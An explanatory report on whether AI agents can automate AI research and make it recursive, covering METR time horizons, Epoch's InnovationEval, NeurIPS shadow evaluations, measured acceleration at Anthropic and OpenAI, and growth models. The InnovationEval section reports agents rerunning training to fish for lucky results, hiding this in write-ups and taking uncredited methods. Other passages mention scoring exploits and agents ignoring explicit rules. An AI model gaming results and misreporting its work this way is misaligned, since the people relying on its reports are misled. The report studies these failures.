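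Coding agents that modify themselves usually keep part of their measured gain when tested on new tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search. On two sets of tasks it had not used, the agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. Self-modification had therefore produced a better coding agent, though the gain was much smaller than on the search tasks. A system that evolved under a rival method lost 3.4 points on one of the two new sets.

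Outside such fields, strong checks are scarce. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how their work can be checked. In 53 of the 55, the check was a program or an exact answer, a simulation, or an attempt to reproduce a published result. The other two were a loop in robotics and one for a narrow task in law. Eight fields had no loops.

Models' lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why some fields have no loops. Models scored between 68% and 81% on tests of economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, about as well as in many fields that do have loops. Researchers may also prefer fields where testing is easy, so the count doesn't prove that loops would fail elsewhere. But loops there will need feedback from experts or physical experiments, and both are slower than a program.

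Tan and colleagues place the replication of machine-learning research on the third of their five levels, below fields where a program or simulation gives the answer. AI research can support a loop because the result of a training run can be measured. But checking a new training method always requires another experiment, with the same noise and the same risk that a small trial won't predict a large one.

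## Can AI agents do the research that produces better models?

AI agents can do much of the engineering in AI research, and they can improve a training method when a program scores every attempt. They have done much worse when they had to invent a method or decide what counts as an answer. The evidence for this weakness comes from a few tests, mostly of models that newer ones have surpassed.

### METR's time horizons

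METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

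P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If the horizon were 40 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks and on 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average, and success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

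In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

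The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, which had few very long ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human completion times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

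When tasks take humans ten times longer, they don't always become harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

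The bigger limitation for judging research ability is that METR mostly used self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR hires to do these tasks also start without background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than to staff who know the project. Agents did substantially worse in follow-up work that judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them by program. METR's staff also check for runs in which a model exploited the scoring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on which exploits METR detected and how it treated them.

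### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is the work METR's own researchers do. Those researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

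Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's staff presumably wouldn't use every design that clears the bar. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR found a similar split when it tested models before their release. Its trial of Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including rating conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026). METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, largely because of Mythos 5.2's speedrun result. METR was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. A model could fall far short of full automation and still speed up a company's research.

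OpenAI rates its models on self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level. In 2025, OpenAI defined that level as being as useful to every OpenAI researcher as an assistant who is a strong mid-career research engineer.

A verdict of "below High" doesn't show how close a model came or what it can already do. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from fairly vague instructions. (Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.) OpenAI advertised that this had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention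 it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use agents, the experiments they run and its models' scores. According to Newsroom America, it found that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

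### Research with a clock

Agents have done best on research problems with a quick automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which the company Prime Intellect had agents run a large automated search over training configurations for the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents beat the company's human baseline. In another experiment they list, agents working in parallel improved a method for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and did better than humans in a limited comparison.

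The speedrun suits an agent because each attempt is short and it's clear what counts as better. But you can't tell from the final time what sort of research produced it. An agent can cut seconds from a run by trying hundreds of combinations of known techniques, whereas one of the largest human gains in the contest came from a new optimizer, Muon. Beating a speedrun baseline is therefore good evidence that agents can search a space of settings, but weaker evidence that they could invent something like Muon.

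### InnovationEval

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test that kind of invention. The agent has to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked the agents to develop any new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline; they didn't have to reproduce SDPO. It then compared their improvement with SDPO's. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain.

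GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to do the whole project themselves, including coming up with the idea, writing the code, running the experiments and analyzing the results.

Sol did better. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the baseline.

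Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of ten runs of the same method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

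The write-ups also gave long descriptions of the new mechanisms, which did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check each result closely, which reduces the benefit of delegating the research. The problem would be worse in a loop with no person checking, because the next round would start from a method that doesn't work.

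Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. For them, the test showed whether they could make a known method work rather than invent one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method as its source, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. It then presented as its main novelty another change that contributed little to its score. Epoch AI separately gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but that didn't close the gap either.

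SDPO works, so Fable 5.1's disappointing results must have come from the implementation, the settings or noise, but the agent treated them as a reason to drop the idea. Human teams make the same mistake, as researchers did for years with SGD. Much of what researchers learn from experience is how to tell a bad idea from a bad trial of a good one. Fable 5.1 failed to do this even though it knew the idea had worked elsewhere.

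One hidden method is weak evidence for a general conclusion, though. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams worked on similar problems at the time and found nothing. A fair comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, and many of them might also fall short of SDPO. The budget was also small for the field. A single short trial in the ScaleRL study used more than an agent's whole budget here, although a smaller model would need less.

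### The shadow evaluations

Agents in InnovationEval still have a number to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues also removed that target, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and asked the researchers who wrote them to state their main research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then worked on the question and wrote its own paper, which the original researchers reviewed as they would a conference submission.

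They had reasons not to rely on ordinary peer review. AI-written papers have already passed it, including one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2, which scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewing at AI conferences is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in. Authors who have spent months on a question are less likely to be impressed by a weak paper.

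One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character from its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for language model calls, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in dry runs.

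The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Data for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, and thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The writing was so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered. They rated originality highest, and the agents' initial ideas were good, much like the directions the human authors had taken. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the results were negative. The final papers presented these weak negative results as real findings.

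Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and made no fundamental change of approach after that. Each run ended with less than half of the $3,000 budget spent and hours left, although the agents could see their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use the budget.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Human reviewers later made many of the same complaints. The agents mostly responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats to what they already had. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that team members disagree about why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had committed to an early view and couldn't use the feedback. The agents also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, so both papers would have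 failed the conference's formal requirements.

The harness, an open program called OpenClaw, could have caused some of these failures, rather than the model. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. A quirk of one model or harness is therefore a less likely explanation, although a harness built for long research projects might still do better than OpenClaw or Codex.

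The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. Bias could shift a borderline score, but these papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The small sample is a more serious problem, because two papers show that agents can fail in this way but not how often they do. The grades also measure whether the research is publishable, while a company only needs a change that improves its next model, even if the agent writes it up badly.

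### Newer models and bigger budgets

None of these open-ended tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several stronger models since. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. METR's ratings for evaluation design also improved. Newer models may therefore not fail in the same ways, but someone would have to rerun the tests to find out.

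These tests are hard to rerun because each new model is trained on more of the research literature, so a hidden method stays hidden only until the next round of training data. InnovationEval's method stopped being hidden within months. Unpublished questions avoid that problem but take up experts' time. Reviewers need days for each paper, and the shadow evaluations involved over a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs.

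Larger budgets might help some agents more than others. OpenRSI, a benchmark still in preview, plans tasks that would give an agent about 5,800 to 20,900 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips per run. One task is to design an optimizer and show that it works on a series of models from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. This would test whether agents can find improvements that still work in larger models, since many improvements found by humans do not. But the agents in the shadow evaluations left half of their model budget unspent, and a larger one would not have helped them.

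### Why proofs are different

The agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't write an acceptable conference paper in six days, but AI had more success in mathematics over the same year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, the start-up Physical Superintelligence had proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

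Part of the explanation is that a valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%, and the checker will identify it. Now suppose an agent tests 500 useless changes to a training recipe and keeps any that beat the baseline by two standard deviations of the noise. About 11 will pass by chance. So when experiments are noisy, extra attempts also produce more false winners, which take further computing to expose.

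A proof checker like Lean can also confirm each smaller claim in a long proof before the rest exists, so a system can safely build on it. Intermediate results in AI research are less reliable. HybridNorm, for instance, helped a small model but made training collapse in a larger one. An agent that had spent a week building on the small-scale result would have lost that week's work.

Research agents also have to decide what to aim for. The Riemann hypothesis states exactly what a solution must establish, and mathematicians agreed long ago that it was worth solving. But an agent investigating how controllable a model's personas are must still choose which models to study, what data to use, what to compare against and how strong the evidence has to be. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made these choices badly, and no checker could have detected the mistakes.

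This contrast can be overstated, because finding a long proof also takes judgement. A system has to decide which intermediate claims to try and when to abandon a route. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A model that can recover from dead ends in a proof of that length may be able to learn to do so in a research project. The comparison is also between different models. Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model, which may be considerably stronger than Opus 4.8.

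Some AI research is also almost as easy to check as mathematics. Researchers can time a new kernel and compare its output with the old one's, and they can measure whether a new training recipe reaches a target loss with less computing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress on problems like these, especially on efficiency, but they don't believe it will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive growth. Their case depends on how much of the remaining progress needs choices that nobody can score. The gains from reasoning models give some reason to doubt it, since much of the improvement came from training on checkable tasks, although people made the decision to train that way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

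## Is AI already speeding up the companies that build it?

AI agents can't yet run a research project alone, but they probably already make researchers at the leading AI companies faster. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's evaluators think models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. The published part of that evidence would also fit a much smaller effect, and Anthropic has kept most of the rest secret. OpenAI has released data showing an even sharper change in one measure, but help from AI is only one of several possible explanations.

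### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

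Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to models. These dates matter because a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still has the previous one, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

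The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commentator puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. At the new rate, a gain of 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, would take about nine months instead of seventeen.

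The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed along the index's scale. If analysts assume that the hardest tasks lie further apart, recent models appear to have improved more. Under METR's alternative assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

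When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

A single large jump can also look like faster progress. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus models and scored well above them. The public models' scores alone could reflect one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since they kept improving quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's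 chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well. The distinction matters because the gain from moving to a larger family of models may not repeat the following year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would be adding about four-fifths of the old pace, and without it the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is only 1.4 times, AI would be adding about a third of the old pace, and the company would be progressing about 1.08 times as fast without it.

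METR reached this figure partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute, which the team is confident did not cause the acceleration. The remaining possible causes are hiring, better methods that people found without much help from AI, and AI itself. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration.

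METR also distinguishes between how the acceleration began and what sustains it. In its view, AI was probably only part of the cause in late 2025 but had become the main one by October 2026. The evidence for this shift isn't public. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

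nostalgebraist suggests another cause. Nobody credited AI agents with the similar speed-up at OpenAI in 2024, because agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This fits METR's view of late 2025 well. It also fits a one-off doubling in pace better than it fits a pace that keeps rising as agents improve, and the published scores cover too short a time to distinguish the two.

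METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this finding.

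The hidden evidence may not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR kept control of its own conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had removed something, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

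Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

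### Code, experiments and self-reports

Companies have more direct figures on what their staff do with AI, but these are less closely tied to how fast models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contribute code faster and run more experiments.

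The number of experiments each researcher runs is a better measure than the amount of code, because developers find better models through experiments. But this number can also rise without help from AI, if a company buys more chips or if researchers divide the same computing among more trials, each smaller and therefore less reliable. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures on code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

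According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of merged code was over 80% by May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress, because some of it does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of its most important work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

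Researchers also do much besides writing code. Suppose coding took 40% of a researcher's time in 2024 and now goes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The same work then takes 65% as long, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. Someone who shifts towards projects that need a lot of code could gain more. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher can do. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the growth in code. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

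Anthropic's staff give higher estimates when asked directly. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times their output without AI. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average was about twelve times for the best internal model. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

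It is hard to know what people mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out a strict reading of the earlier figure, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post calls an effect that large very unlikely. Someone who answered "four times" may have been thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most.

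People can also be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is poor evidence about 2026, but the trial still shows that developers can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on work they have just done.

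METR (2026) later collected new data on how AI affects developers' speed, and this time the results leaned towards a speed-up. But the experiment had become harder to run as AI improved, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A trial that loses those people and tasks will probably underestimate the benefit.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic used the survey to support the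 claim that AI could not yet do the research, and later polls suggest that AI helps enormously, but such surveys are weak evidence for either claim.

Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, models could be improving only twice as fast, because faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress might take a roughly tenfold speed-up of research labour.

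### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining-loss record avoids the problem of self-reports because it measures the models directly. Pachocki published it in November 2026 to give companies a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. OpenAI tested its models on unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, date the change in trend to February 2026, when loss began falling about seven times faster, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022.

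Starting from a loss of 0.90, roughly where OpenAI's models stood for most of 2023 to 2025, the two rates would have these effects over a year:

| Fall in loss per year | Loss after a year | Typical probability given to the correct token | Growth in computing needed with unchanged methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.878 | 41.6%, up from 40.7% | 1.6 times |
| 0.156 | 0.744 | 47.5%, up from 40.7% | 45 times |

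The last column uses the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, taken from the optimizer studies. The exponent for OpenAI's models and code may be quite different, so these figures are only a rough guide. Under such a law, steady growth in computing lowers the loss by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets slightly smaller. A sudden acceleration therefore needs a larger increase in computing, better methods or a change in what the test measures.

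More computing could explain a large part of it. Nine months at the faster rate would lower the loss from 0.90 to about 0.78, which under the same law takes about 16 times as much computing. The computing used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a company that fell two years behind and then caught up would increase its computing about 17-fold. gw gives a similar account, in which OpenAI had spare computing to use once it had fixed its pretraining problems.

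GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt that more computing alone caused the improvement. OpenAI made it much larger than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 3% lower, and the formula would predict that gain from less than twice the computing. If OpenAI used far more than that, additional computing helps less on this test than the formula suggests, and the fall in 2026 would have required even more computing. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

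gw's account also includes better methods, in the form of a two-year backlog of research. That research need not have become any faster for the loss to drop suddenly. If a company finds improvements at a steady rate but puts them into a new base model only every two years, its record will be flat for two years and then fall steeply.

The choice of test data could exaggerate the change. If a company trained its models on more code, they would do better on a test made of code but might not improve as much on other text. The test set is also small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

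Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later change look sharper. It would not explain why the loss fell so much in 2026.

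The effect on what models can do seems to have been much smaller than sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note from 5 December about why the loss breaks its trend while two capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, stay on theirs. METR proposes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a model with better pretraining might gain less from reasoning at length than earlier models did. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than its usual research.

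Help from AI is the least certain explanation, at least for the start of the fall. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a model released in March 2026 would have begun pretraining by about the end of 2025, and OpenAI would have chosen most of the method before then. Agents could already help with the engineering at that point, but they were much weaker than the ones behind OpenAI's September announcement. AI could have contributed more to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pretraining gw places five to six months later. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

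The most likely explanation is that OpenAI caught up on delayed scaling and applied a backlog of research. AI probably helped, but nobody outside the company can measure how much. METR's assessment is better evidence that AI speeds up research, because the evaluators could use internal data and interviews to compare explanations. But METR assessed Anthropic, and its conclusion that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration there doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI.

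### What people still decide

People still direct the research at both companies. OpenAI's staff set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic has tested both kinds of work, carrying out a task and choosing what to do next. In one test, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so training a real model would not get 52 times faster.

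To test judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better in 64% of 129 such moments, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is. If the two kinds were equally common, always following Mythos Preview would improve on the researcher's choice in only about 42% of cases.

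In the speed-up at Anthropic, Claude is helping people build its successor. This is self-improvement in the broad sense, which doesn't require Claude to choose the research agenda. It is recursive only if each new model raises the pace again. A single rise in pace, even a doubling, could come from one improvement in tools that the company keeps using.

The published estimates have risen, but that is weak evidence that the pace is still increasing. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. The rise from 1.7 to METR's 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data. Showing that the pace keeps increasing would take scores from several more generations of models on tasks that the newest models can't already solve. METR warns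 that Anthropic's benchmarks are running short of such tasks.

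## Would automating the experiments make progress compound?

Progress could compound if AI did the research, because each improvement would add to the effort available for finding the next. But the next one would also be harder to find, so progress would compound only if effort grew fast enough to make up for that. Published estimates differ on whether it would. Much of the dispute is about compute for experiments, which AI systems would need just as human researchers do.

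### The growth model

Most analyses adapt a model that economists use for research in general. In this model, software quality, S, is how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. Raising S takes labour to come up with ideas and write code, and compute to test the ideas. Raising S also gets harder over time, because researchers can find each idea only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up.

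In symbols,

growth rate of S ∝ (L^a × K^(1−a))^λ × S^(−β)

where L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and a is labour's weight, between 0 and 1. The return to effort, λ, is how strongly progress responds to more research, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Since S has no natural unit, λ and β mean little separately. What matters for acceleration is their ratio.

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. If AI does it, L also grows with S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more productive ones. Suppose L doubles whenever S doubles, while K stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(aλ−β), so growth accelerates if aλ > β and slows if aλ < β.

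Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. If compute didn't matter at all (a = 1), growth would rise by about 15% with each doubling of S. If labour and compute mattered equally (a = 0.5), it would fall by about 24%. Over ten doublings the difference becomes very large:

| Labour's weight (a) | Change in growth rate per doubling of S | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15% | 2.9 years |
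| 0.83 | none | 5 years |
| 0.7 | −10% | 8.7 years |
| 0.5 | −24% | 23.5 years |

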